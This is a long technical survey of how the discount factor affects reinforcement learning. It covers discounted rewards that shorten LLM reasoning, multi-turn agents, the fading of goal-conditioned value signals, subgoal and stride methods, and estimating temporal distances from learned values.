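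The main theorem of Ayoub and colleagues (2025) covers tasks of limited length where a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In these tasks, every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average. The proof uses the expansion of the value near γ = 1. When γ is close enough to 1, a policy with higher accuracy p has a higher value, and if two policies have the same p, the second term gives a higher value to the one with the lower average correct-answer length L.

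The theorem also holds when only some policies are available, such as those a given network can represent. This matters because no real model can produce every policy. Any finite set of policies has a Blackwell threshold below 1, for the same reason a finite environment does.

Ayoub and colleagues conclude that, up to a point, accuracy and length do not conflict. The theorem supports this in a limited sense, since discounting removes reasoning that does not improve accuracy, but if the most accurate policy has to reason at length, the Blackwell-optimal policy does too. The theorem also gives no practical value for γ, because the paper's explicit bound on the threshold depends on the number of states, and for a language model every possible text is a state. Below the threshold, the model should give up some accuracy for brevity. At γ = 0.9999 per token, for example, 100 more tokens are worth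 writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than about 1% of its current level.

They searched for the lowest γ that preserved accuracy during training, and applied the discount only to reasoning tokens and only to the reward for correctness. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker required or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also added a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model, because a model that changes too quickly under discounting can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

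They compared discounted and undiscounted training on four models:

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Mean tokens, undiscounted | Mean tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
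| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became shorter in all twelve combinations of model and test, by 13% to 43%. Accuracy fell in three of them, by at most 1.2 points. The larger gains in accuracy are weak evidence that brevity helps. The gain on AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, amounts to fewer than two problems, and the theorem does not predict any gain.

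For each model, they reported the γ that gave the shortest responses among those that matched undiscounted accuracy in training. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists for these models, but not that any value near 1 will work. In a separate test on Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ kept shortening the responses and eventually reduced accuracy.

With a single γ, cutting the same number of tokens also raises the reward more for a short answer than for a long one. At γ = 0.999, cutting a correct answer from 200 tokens to 100 raises its reward by 0.086, while cutting one from 1,200 to 1,100 adds only 0.032. The training method that Ayoub and colleagues used compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. *Learning When to Think* (2026) points out that discounting before this comparison ties the strength of the training signal to the length of the answers in the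 group. Its own method gives each reasoning mode a separate discount.

#### Agents that act over many turns

Discounting did clear harm in a test on agents that use tools. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where tasks can take dozens of turns. They rewarded each turn for the progress it made and compared γ = 0.95 per turn with γ = 1:

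| Model size | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9B | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35B | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to a "length tax". When several attempts at a task all succeed, the shortest almost always receives the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. Compared with a standard undiscounted method, the runs at γ = 0.95 were 9% shorter for the 4B model and 20% shorter for the 9B model. Most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard tasks.

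This is compatible with the theorem, because γ = 0.95 is not close to 1 for tasks of this length. Its effective horizon is 20 turns, and success after 20 turns is worth 36% of immediate success. An extra turn to check the work is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 5% of its current level.

But the exact values explain only part of the loss. If a task cannot succeed in fewer than 30 turns, stopping early earns no completion reward, so an agent that knew this would take all 30 turns at any γ above 0. The trained model uses one network for both easy and hard tasks, and a tendency to take few turns, learned on the easy tasks, may carry over to the hard ones.

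## How the discount factor limits learned goal-conditioned values

The goal-conditioned values discussed so far were exact. Nobody can compute exact values for a robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities, so a neural network estimates V(s, g) from examples. The discount factor then also determines how large the differences between values are compared with the network's errors, and how many steps of error can add up.

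### Learning from the network's own estimates

In offline learning, the setting for most of the work below, the network learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs without rewards. The training algorithm picks a recorded step from a state s to the next state s′, and a goal g, often a state that the same run reached later. If the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches g, the value of s on that route should equal −1 + γV(s′, g), so the algorithm moves the network's estimate for s toward that number.

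The true V(s′, g) is unknown, so the algorithm uses the network's current estimate instead (bootstrapping). The target is certain only at the goal, where the value is 0. Correct values have to spread backward from the goal through a chain of estimates as long as the route to it.

An error at s′ passes to s multiplied by γ, and s adds its own residual, the gap between its estimate and its target. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that along a fixed route in a deterministic environment, the error at a state is exactly its own residual, plus γ times the next state's residual, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on to the goal. Some residual always remains in practice, because the network cannot fit every value, training eventually stops, and the targets come from a slightly outdated copy of the network. Training reduces the individual residuals,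 but many small ones can still add up to a large error over a long route.

### The signal fades with distance

Under the step penalty, a state d steps from the goal has an exact value of −(1−γ^d)/(1−γ). Moving one step closer raises this value by γ^(d−1). At γ = 0.99, the gain is 0.37 at d = 100, 0.0066 at d = 500 and about 0.00004 at d = 1,000.

Every state more than 500 steps from the goal has a value between −99.34 and −100, as does every state from which the agent can't reach the goal. If a network's estimates are off by 0.1, a thousandth of the full range, they usually still show which of two neighbouring states is closer to a goal 100 steps away, but for a goal 500 steps away their ranking is close to chance. Using a reward of 1 on arrival instead doesn't avoid the problem, because it makes both the gain from one step and the range of values 100 times smaller.

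The policy learns from these differences. In advantage-weighted regression, a common training method, the policy imitates recorded actions, weighting each by e^(βA), where A is the advantage, estimated as the rise in value after the action, and β is a constant, often 3. With exact values at γ = 0.99 and a goal 100 steps away, a step toward the goal gets a weight of 3.0 and a step away gets 0.33. At 500 steps, the weights are 1.02 and 0.98, so the policy imitates good and bad moves almost equally. An error of 0.1 in the advantage changes a weight by about a third, far more than the gap between the two weights at 500 steps. *HIQL* (2023) describes this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio for distant goals.

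### What a higher γ costs

At γ = 0.999, one step of progress at d = 1,000 is worth 0.37 instead of 0.00004. But the lowest possible value also falls from −100 to −1,000, and a network that has to cover a wider range will tend to make larger errors. If the errors are a fixed share of the range, then the gain from one step also has to be measured as a share of the range, which is (1−γ)γ^(d−1):

| γ | Goal 10 steps away | Goal 100 steps away | Goal 1,000 steps away |
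|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0.00004% |
| 0.999 | 0.099% | 0.091% | 0.037% |
| 0.9999 | 0.010% | 0.0099% | 0.0090% |

For a goal at distance d, this share is largest when 1−γ = 1/d, so the best effective horizon equals the distance to the goal. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the share more than 800 times larger at 1,000 steps, but about nine times smaller at 10 steps. Real networks won't follow the fixed-share assumption exactly, but choosing γ for distant goals still loses some precision near the goal.

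A higher γ also lets more residuals accumulate. If the residuals are independent and similar in size, Xu and colleagues' formula implies that the total error levels off at about 7 times the size of one residual at γ = 0.99, and 22 times at γ = 0.999. If they all have the same sign, for example because the network pulls every estimate toward zero, the total can reach 100 times the size of one residual at γ = 0.99, and 1,000 times at γ = 0.999. A lower γ limits this accumulation but weakens the signal from distant goals.

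In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested accumulation without discounting, using a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of −1. They compared a version of Q-learning that uses an estimate after every step with one that first adds up 64 recorded rewards, which makes the chain of estimates 64 times shorter.

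The two versions had similar residuals, but the one-step version's values had much larger errors, which grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all. Since γ was 1, discounting cannot have caused these errors.

In a similar test, Xu and colleagues found that the one-step error rose about a thousandfold as the chain grew from 512 to 4,096 states. Accumulating equal residuals over a chain eight times as long can raise their sum at most eightfold, so the residuals must have grown as well.

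Longer targets have a weakness too, because they follow the recorded actions even when those actions were bad. When Xu and colleagues replaced only 0.2% of the actions in their data with wrong ones, about 12% of the 64-step windows contained a mistake, and the 64-step method failed. Their method extends a target through a recorded action only if the network rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. It succeeded in 74% of attempts on six groups of simulated robot tasks, compared with 49% for the best method with a fixed target length.

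A very high γ can work when the chain of estimates is short. For robot tasks lasting 1,000 to 5,000 steps, Xu and colleagues used γ = 0.9999 but shortened the chain by making each decision cover 25 steps. Their method reached 82% with targets of up to 200 steps, compared with 46% for targets fixed at 200 steps and 53% for targets fixed at 100. These results come from a single training run per task.

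### Subgoals and longer strides

Another way to strengthen the signal is to compare states farther apart. HIQL (Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning) trains two policies from one value function. The high-level policy picks a subgoal some steps ahead, and the low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. The subgoal is typically 25 steps ahead in the smaller robots' mazes and 100 in the humanoid's. At γ = 0.99, moving 25 steps closer to a goal 500 steps away raises the value by 0.19, compared with 0.0066 for a single step. For a goal 1,000 steps away, however, moving 25 steps closer raises the value by only 0.0012.

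In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested which of HIQL's two policies fails in long tasks. They used eight mazes from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data. In many of the mazes, HIQL succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts. Success rose to around 90% when the researchers kept the low-level policy but gave it ideal subgoals, each being the next maze cell on the shortest route. The low-level policy could therefore follow good subgoals, but the high-level policy failed to choose them.

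Along an expert route to a goal, the learned value should be higher at the later of any two states. For states 100 steps apart in the largest humanoid maze, it was higher at the later state in only 71% of cases. In the other cases, the advantage has the wrong sign, so training discourages subgoals that lead toward the goal.

Option-aware temporal abstraction (OTA) changes how the high-level policy's value function learns. Each update uses the value estimate from n recorded steps ahead but applies only one penalty of −1 and one factor of γ to all n steps. With n = 20, a goal 1,000 steps away is treated as if it were 50 steps away, which weakens the discounting and shortens the chain of estimates.

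Raising γ can reproduce the first effect without the second. Apart from rounding to whole strides, a stride of n gives the same exact values as a discount factor of γ^(1/n), divided by about n. For γ = 0.995 and n = 20, the equivalent discount factor is about 0.99975, with an effective horizon of roughly 4,000 steps. Ahn and colleagues trained HIQL with γ^(1/n) and compared it with standard HIQL and OTA:

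| Maze and data | Success: HIQL | Success: HIQL, higher γ | Success: OTA | Correct order: HIQL | Correct order: HIQL, higher γ | Correct order: OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze, exploratory runs | 4% | 3% | 75% | 75% | 76% | 97% |
| Giant ant maze, short runs | 2% | 0% | 37% | 91% | 79% | 94% |
| Large humanoid maze, short runs | 12% | 22% | 57% | 76% | 75% | 89% |
| Giant humanoid maze, short runs | 28% | 2% | 79% | 71% | 72% | 94% |

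Raising γ did not reproduce OTA's gains in any of the four tasks. The success rates for standard HIQL in the two humanoid mazes are uncertain, because the paper's full results give different figures, 28% and 3%. If those figures are correct, raising γ did not improve success in any of the tasks.

Success rates alone could mislead here, because raising γ also makes the values up to 20 times larger, which changes the weights in policy training. The share of correctly ordered pairs doesn't depend on scale, and the higher γ did not raise it by more than a percentage point. This supports the view that OTA's advantage comes mainly from its shorter chain of estimates.

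### No single stride suits every distance

A long stride removes differences in value between states near the goal. With n = 20, a state one step from the goal and a state 20 steps from it are both one stride away, so their exact values are equal. Ahn and colleagues chose n separately for each task, from 4 to 20, and found that the ordering of values got worse again when n was too large.

Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, make the trade-off exact. Suppose a subgoal is Δ steps closer to a goal that is d steps away, and the value function uses a stride of k. If fractions of a stride count, the subgoal's advantage is

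A = γ^((d−Δ)/k) × (1−γ^(Δ/k))/(1−γ).

They call the first factor reachability. It rises toward 1 as k grows, because the remaining distance takes fewer strides and discounting shrinks the value less. The second factor, resolution, falls toward 0 as k grows, because the subgoal's lead of Δ steps becomes a smaller fraction of one stride. For a subgoal 25 steps closer, at γ = 0.99, the formula gives these advantages:

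| Stride | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 200 steps away | Goal 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.76 |

Dutenhefner and colleagues prove that the best stride grows with distance and is about −d ln γ when Δ is small compared with d. At γ = 0.99 and d = 1,000, this is 10 steps. The goal is then about 100 strides away, which matches the effective horizon. Similarly, the best γ earlier gave an effective horizon equal to d. With β = 3, increasing the stride from 1 to 10 raises the subgoal's weight in policy training from 1.004 to about 16.

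To test whether learned values behave this way, the researchers trained a separate value function for each stride. They measured the rank correlation between each subgoal's advantage and the progress it made through the maze. A correlation of 1 means the values rank subgoals perfectly, and 0 means they don't help rank them. In a maze navigated by a simple moving point, the correlation for a stride of 1 fell to about 0 at a distance of 0.4 on the paper's scale, while for a stride of 8 it was still about 0.5 at twice that distance.

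The best stride grew with distance in every environment, as the formula predicts, but it peaked at 3 in an ant maze and at 13 in a humanoid maze. The researchers measured progress along the shortest path through the maze, which is only a proxy for the number of steps a robot needs.

Generalized Implicit Temporal Abstraction (GITA) trains one value network that takes the stride as an extra input. To train the high-level policy, it computes the weight e^(βA), where A is the advantage, for strides of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21, and averages the five weights. A stride that gives no signal for a goal has an advantage near 0 and so a weight near 1, while a clearly positive advantage produces a large weight. The method therefore favours suitable strides without first estimating the distance.

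GITA's average success rate over 23 OGBench tasks was 60%, 25 percentage points above HIQL and 7 above OTA. The comparison with OTA is less certain. In the 13 mazes where the agent observes its state directly, Dutenhefner and colleagues list an average of 66% for OTA, but Ahn and colleagues' own results average 73%, the same as GITA's average in those mazes.

Compared with those earlier results, GITA's advantage in these mazes is that it doesn't need a stride chosen for each task. It still needs some tuning, since the researchers chose γ separately for each task. According to the formula for the best stride, changing γ also changes which strides work.

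Without the stride input, the network learned a single value that blended all strides, and success in the giant point maze fell from 82% to 40%. GITA did poorly at moving blocks with a robot arm when it observed the state directly. It succeeded in 15% of attempts with one block, compared with 68% for a method without subgoals. These tasks last at most 200 steps, so the fading signal is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Dutenhefner and colleagues suggest the cause is the way scripted controllers generated the data, which can make it unclear which subgoal to predict.

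### What would remain without discounting

At γ = 1, one step of progress changes the value by exactly 1 at every distance, so discounting causes the signal to fade. Bootstrapping error accumulates over long chains, and discounting partly limits it. Removing the discount factor alone does not make learned values reliable. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, high-level values from a quasimetric method, which learns undiscounted distances, gave 12% success in the giant humanoid maze, compared with 92% for OTA.

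Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a failure that can occur without discounting or bootstrapping. In their model, taken from the original work on HIQL, an agent moves left or right along a line toward a goal T steps away. With γ = 1, the exact value is minus the distance to the goal. The learned value is the exact value plus random noise whose typical size is proportional to that distance.

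An agent without subgoals compares the values of its two neighbouring states. Those values differ by 2 at any distance, but the noise grows with T, so the choice becomes more random as the goal gets farther away. With subgoals k steps away, the high-level policy compares states that are 2k apart, and the low-level policy only needs values for a target k steps away. For T = 1,000 and k = 25, the formulas give these chances of moving in the wrong direction:

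| Noise as a share of the distance | Without subgoals | With subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 49% | 31% |

Subgoals nearly eliminate mistakes when the noise is small but help much less when it is large. In the model, noise grows in proportion to distance and is independent between states. But learned values for neighbouring states often share much of their error, and the shared part cancels when the agent compares them. The percentages therefore illustrate the mechanism and do not predict error rates.

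Zhang and colleagues propose diffusion subgoal planning, which avoids comparing values at the high level. It trains a generative model on recorded states k steps ahead, with and without information about the final goal. When the agent acts, the difference between the two versions steers the generated subgoals toward the goal. The low-level policy still learns from values, but only for nearby targets.

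In the line model, this method beats HIQL exactly when the generator picks the wrong direction less often than HIQL's value comparison does. With 5% noise, T = 1,000 and k = 25, the generator has to be wrong less than 24% of the time. The method removes one source of error that grows with distance, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may also become less accurate for distant goals or where data is sparse. They report better results than earlier methods on a range of tasks, especially in large mazes.

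#### When distant goals carry little information

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) shows that training on distant goals can make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones. The researchers trained policies on goals taken from later in each recorded run and varied how far ahead those goals were. At test time, an ideal planner gave every policy a sequence of nearby subgoals at the same fixed distance, so the subgoals were equally easy and only the policies' training differed.

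In one set of experiments, the delay before the training goal followed a geometric distribution with parameter γ, so a higher γ made distant goals more common. This γ was used only to choose training goals, not to discount reward. As training goals moved farther away, policies trained by behavioural cloning became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals. Behavioural cloning imitates recorded actions without using values, so neither discounted reward nor bootstrapping error can explain this decline. Policies trained with reinforcement learning also got worse, but by less.

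This happens because you can infer little about the next action from a distant goal. Suppose two paths around a lake meet again on the far side. A walker who is later recorded at a bench on the left-hand path must have turned left, but one who is later recorded on the far side could have turned either way. Similarly, a robot can put three blocks in place in up to six orders, so you can't tell from the final arrangement which block it moved first.

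Zhou and colleagues measure this with the mutual information between action and goal, which is how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the action when the state is known. They prove that this mutual information never increases as the goal moves farther into the future, if the policy that produced the recordings chose each action based only on the current state.

They also bound how much a trained policy can depend on its goal, for policies that reweight recorded actions by their estimated values. The average squared difference between such a policy and one that ignores the goal is at most the mutual information plus β²/8 times the average squared gap between the highest and lowest action values. Discounting shrinks this gap for distant goals.

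With β = 3 and exact values, the value term is about 0.0002 at γ = 0.99 for an agent that can step toward or away from a goal 500 steps away. At γ = 1 the term is 4.5, which imposes no limit because the squared difference cannot exceed 1. Discounting removes the help that values could give, but mutual information is lost at any discount factor.

The researchers also measured how strongly each policy's actions responded to small changes in its inputs. As training goals became more distant, policies responded relatively less to the goal and more to the current state, even when the goal was close. Replacing some training goals with unrelated states had a similar effect. These measurements capture only local responses and do not directly estimate mutual information.

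To restore the response to the goal, Zhou and colleagues first trained a teacher policy on nearby goals only. They then trained the full policy to match both the teacher's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly. They call matching these changes Sobolev bootstrapping. Adding it to a method that already matched the teacher's actions raised success from 40% to 57% on tasks with two blocks and from 4% to 30% with three. When the robot had to move only one of three blocks, success rose from 18% to 74%. Sobolev bootstrapping changes how the policy learns but not the value function's training objective or discount factor, so these gains do not depend on a stronger value signal from distant goals.

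## How temporal-distance estimates depend on the discount factor

A policy can choose between neighbouring states using any values that rank them correctly, but a planner that adds up the legs of a route needs the number of steps in each leg, which it usually has to recover from learned values. The discount factor determines how much an error in the value distorts the recovered distance. In random environments, it also changes what that distance measures.

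### Converting values into steps

With a reward of 1 on arrival, the number of steps is the logarithm of the exact value, as noted earlier:

d = log_γ V.

With a penalty of −1 per step until arrival, Opryshko and colleagues first multiply the value by (1−γ) and add 1, which leaves γ^d:

d = log_γ(1 + (1−γ)V).

At γ = 0.99, for example, a value of 0.366 under the first reward and −63.4 under the second both mean 100 steps.

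Both formulas take the logarithm of an estimate of γ^d, so a fixed error in that estimate matters more as γ^d shrinks. The error in steps is roughly the error in γ^d divided by (1−γ)γ^d. Suppose the estimate is off by 0.001, which at γ = 0.99 corresponds to an error of 0.1 in the step-penalty value:

| True distance | γ = 0.99, estimate too high | γ = 0.99, estimate too low | γ = 0.999, estimate too high | γ = 0.999, estimate too low |
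|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.7 | 100.3 | 98.9 | 101.1 |
| 500 | 486 | 516 | 498 | 502 |
| 1,000 | 683 | no solution | 997 | 1,003 |

At γ = 0.99, the exact value for a goal 1,000 steps away is 0.00004. An estimate that is 0.001 too low is negative and has no logarithm, so Opryshko and colleagues clip the distance to keep it finite. An estimate that is 0.001 too high is more dangerous for a planner because it makes the goal look 317 steps closer than it is.

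Raising γ to 0.999 nearly removes the error at 1,000 steps but makes the error at 100 steps four times larger. The errors in the table are calculated as if the network were equally accurate at both discount factors. This is optimistic with bootstrapping, because a higher γ lets more errors accumulate.

Some methods skip the conversion. Lee and Kwon (2025), in *Temporal Distance-aware Transition Augmentation for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, train a distance with a discounted penalty of −1 per step and interpret the result directly as the length of the shortest path. For a shortest path of d steps, the exact result is (1−γ^d)/(1−γ), which is close to d only when d is well below the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, it is 63 for a distance of 100 steps, 87 for 200 and 99 for 500. These values rank states correctly, but they don't add up along a route. Two legs of 100 steps total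 127, while a single leg of 200 steps is 87, so a planner that minimised the total would always prefer one long leg.

### When outcomes are random

The value averages γ^T over runs, so when outcomes are random, the distance recovered from its logarithm differs from the average arrival time. In the teleporter example from Chowdhury and colleagues, the agent arrives after either 2 or 11 steps with equal probability, for an average of 6.5. The recovered distance is 3.0 steps at γ = 0.5, 5.5 at γ = 0.9 and 6.4 at γ = 0.99, because a low γ gives early arrivals most of the weight.

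A risk of failure has a much larger effect. For the policy that arrives in 5 steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise never arrives, the recovered distance is 7 steps at γ = 0.9, 27 at γ = 0.99 and 228 at γ = 0.999. The 20% chance of failure adds steps to the recovered distance in proportion to the effective horizon.

For any fixed policy, the recovered distance never decreases as γ rises, and it approaches the expected arrival time as γ approaches 1. This limit is 6.5 for the teleporter and infinite for the policy that can fail. Distances from networks trained at different discount factors are therefore not comparable, even if both networks are perfect.

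At any single γ, however, a discounted distance can behave like a distance. *Learning Temporal Distances* proves this for the successor distance. For each policy, consider the ratio of the discounted time it spends at g when it starts at g to the discounted time it spends at g when it starts at s. The successor distance from s to g is the logarithm of the lowest ratio any policy achieves. Using a ratio makes the distance from a goal to itself zero, even if the agent cannot stay there.

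The division also cancels everything that happens after the first arrival, so the successor distance is minus the logarithm of the highest achievable average of γ^T. It equals the recovered number of steps multiplied by ln(1/γ). For the deterministic case, the paper equates the successor distance with the hitting time and leaves out this factor. At γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away has a successor distance of about 1, not 100.

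The successor distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour from s to g through a waypoint w is never shorter than the direct distance. If the agent follows the best policy for reaching w and then switches to the best policy for reaching g, what happens after w depends only on being at w. The average of γ raised to the total time is therefore the product of the averages for the two legs. The best policy from s to g makes this average at least as large, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

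The least expected arrival time obeys the same inequality, but it is infinite whenever every policy has some chance of never reaching the goal. The successor distance is finite as long as the agent has some chance of reaching the goal, but it combines delay and risk in a proportion that depends on γ.

### Contrastive methods: γ decides which pairs the network sees

Contrastive methods train a network to give a high score to a state paired with a later state from the same run, and a low score to mismatched pairs. The network doesn't learn from its own estimates, so errors don't accumulate from one estimate to the next.

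The discount factor affects temporal-distance estimates through sampling, because the delay between the two sampled states follows a geometric distribution with parameter 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, about 10% of pairs are at most 10 steps apart, and only about 4 in 100,000 are more than 1,000 steps apart. At γ = 0.999, those shares are about 1% and 37%. A low γ therefore limits the range of the estimates because the network is almost never trained on distant pairs.

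Since both states in a matching pair come from one run, the network also learns little about routes that combine several runs. *Learning Temporal Distances* addresses this by building the triangle inequality into the network. The score is a term that depends only on the goal, minus a distance that the network's structure forces to obey the inequality. If one run connects s to w and another connects w to g, the distance from s to g cannot exceed the distance from s to w plus the distance from w to g.

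In a two-dimensional navigation test where some goals required the agent to combine recorded runs, the new method reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, while the best earlier method reached about 50%. In the two largest ant mazes, its one-step version succeeded in 68% and 75% of attempts, compared with 49% and 54% for a contrastive method without the triangle inequality. All the networks were small, so the comparison may not hold for larger ones.

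Park, Son and colleagues (2026) tested whether raising γ extends the range of standard contrastive learning in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, using long robot tasks and γ = 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. Success rates were low at all three values, and raising γ did not close the gap to the researchers' own method, C-Slerp, which kept γ at 0.99. They suggest that the network becomes worse at distinguishing near goals from far ones when distant pairs dominate the training data. This is plausible, since the share of pairs at most 10 steps apart falls from 10% to 1% as γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, but they did not test the explanation separately.

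C-Slerp represents each state as a point on a high-dimensional sphere and learns a rotation that predicts where the agent will be after one geometrically distributed delay. It extends its range by applying the rotation several times, once for each delay. The planner favours the number of rotations whose prediction best matches the goal, then computes waypoints by interpolating on the sphere.

Ten jumps at γ = 0.99 and one jump at γ = 0.999 both cover about 1,000 steps on average. The total of the ten jumps has a standard deviation of about 315 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the single jump, whose shortest delays are also its most likely. Chaining ten jumps therefore gives a much more specific prediction about a goal 1,000 steps away.

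C-Slerp learned to stack up to eight cubes without demonstrations, and it was the only method tested that succeeded on every stacking task with a gripper. When Park and colleagues fixed the number of waypoints, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower. These experiments measured success, not the accuracy of the distance estimates. The agents also collected their own data, so standard contrastive learning may have failed partly because its agent never explored far enough.

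### Quasimetric methods: no discount at all

A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but can differ by direction, as temporal distance does on a slope that takes longer to climb than to descend. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) fits models with this structure to optimal goal-reaching values and gives theoretical guarantees that the method recovers them.

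*TLDR* (Bae, Park and Lee, 2024) uses the same training objective, which has no discount factor. The network learns to make the distances between randomly chosen states as large as possible while keeping the average distance across a recorded step at or below 1.

States are like beads joined by a string of length 1 for each recorded step. When two beads are pulled apart, the shortest chain of strings between them goes taut first, and its length is the number of steps on the shortest recorded route. Similarly, if no single step is longer than 1, the triangle inequality keeps the learned distance between two states from exceeding the length of any recorded route between them. Pushing the states apart raises the distance until it equals the length of the shortest recorded route.

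This objective also has a limited range, because it gives less weight to pairs of states that are already far apart and so pushes them apart less strongly. The distance between two states corresponds to a number of steps only if the recorded steps connect them.

Bae and colleagues reward the agent for each reduction in learned distance to the goal. With accurate distances, one step of progress earns the same reward whether the goal is 10 steps away or 1,000. In two large ant mazes, their agent reached a much wider variety of goals than two earlier methods did. However, they measured straight-line distance between learned representations. This distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a move that the agent can't undo.

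Later benchmarks show that removing γ from the objective does not guarantee good results. In tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, the method from Wang and colleagues succeeded in 84% of attempts in a maze where the agent had to combine short recorded runs, and no other method exceeded 34%. But the same method averaged only 12% on ten other deterministic tasks.

The objective also mishandles randomness, because it treats every recorded step as one the agent can take at will. If a teleporter once sent the agent next to the goal, the learned distance through the teleporter is short, however unlikely that outcome was. The method averaged 14% on four tasks with teleporters, the lowest of ten methods. It also did poorly on the deterministic tasks, so randomness may not be the main cause of the low score.

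### Building long distances from short ones

Divide-and-conquer methods keep the discount but avoid long chains of estimates. They rely on the value of a route in a deterministic environment being the product of the values of its parts. Jeon and Lee split a recorded segment at its midpoint and keep splitting until every piece is a single step with a value of γ. Training then works up from the single steps, setting the value of each longer segment to the product of the values of its halves. A segment of 1,024 steps needs 10 levels of splitting, compared with about 1,000 successive updates in one-step learning.

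The tree and the one-step chain use the same number of estimates to reach the final one. If each update for a distance above one step shortened its estimate by 0.1 steps, both would make the 1,024-step distance about 102 steps too short. The tree is more accurate when errors grow with distance. If each update instead shortened its estimate by 0.1% of the true distance, the final distance would be 1% too short with the tree and 51% too short with the chain, because the chain includes hundreds of long-distance estimates whose errors add up.

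Jeon and Lee measured this on the combination lock described earlier, with up to 2,048 states. As the lock grew, errors in their method's values barely changed, while errors in two alternatives rose quickly. The order of training also mattered. In the giant humanoid maze, the method succeeded in 93% of attempts, but in only 18% when the researchers trained long segments before short ones.

The tree alone learns only the length of the recorded route, which may include detours. With a second training objective, the method can find shortcuts by combining runs. The full method succeeded in an average of 64% of attempts across five of the hardest OGBench tasks, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. A hierarchical method still did better at moving cubes, even though those tasks are shorter than the giant maze, so task length is not the only thing that limits performance.

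#### Lucky steps

Jeon and Lee state that their method assumes deterministic dynamics. Chowdhury and colleagues show that Transitive RL, the earlier method that both papers build on, can underestimate distances when that assumption fails. It gives each recorded step a value of γ, as if the agent could repeat that outcome whenever it wanted. They prove that the idealised update converges to the length of the shortest route on which every random event turns out in the agent's favour. For the teleporter at γ = 0.99, the estimate is 2 steps instead of 6.4, and more data does not correct it.

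The error comes from the single steps, not from how the method combines them, because the triangle inequality also holds in random environments. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore add a target based on the network's estimate for the recorded next state, which averages over good and bad outcomes. They also draw goals from the whole dataset, so the network learns about pairs of states that never appear in the same run.

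| Tasks | Transitive RL | With the repair | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with teleporters | 32.5% | 42.2% | 38.0% |
| Five that require combining short runs | 9.8% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| Ten deterministic | 55.2% | 72.7% | 53.5% |

Much of the improvement must come from the wider choice of goals, because the gains were larger on the deterministic tasks than on those with teleporters. The method also gives less weight to goals that became reachable only through a lucky outcome. It limits each weight to between 1/2 and 2 before rescaling, a range that may be too narrow to offset very unlikely outcomes.

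With divide and conquer, range depends less on γ and more on whether recorded routes connect the states and whether the agent can repeat the recorded steps. But the conversion error remains because the network stores discounted values.

### Searching over short distances

Opryshko and colleagues change how the agent uses the trained network without changing the network itself. Their method, Test-Time Graph Search, samples states from the recorded data and converts the learned value for each pair of states into a distance. It then finds the shortest path to the goal through these states. The existing policy follows the path by aiming for the farthest waypoint within a set number of steps.

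In a shortest-path search, a single underestimated distance can create a false shortcut that redirects the whole route. The researchers call these shortcuts "wormholes" and discourage them by penalizing hops at or above a threshold τ. The search counts a hop shorter than τ at its estimated length, but counts a hop of estimated length x ≥ τ as x × 1000^(x/τ). A hop of exactly τ therefore counts as a thousand times its length, so the search uses long hops only when it has no alternative.

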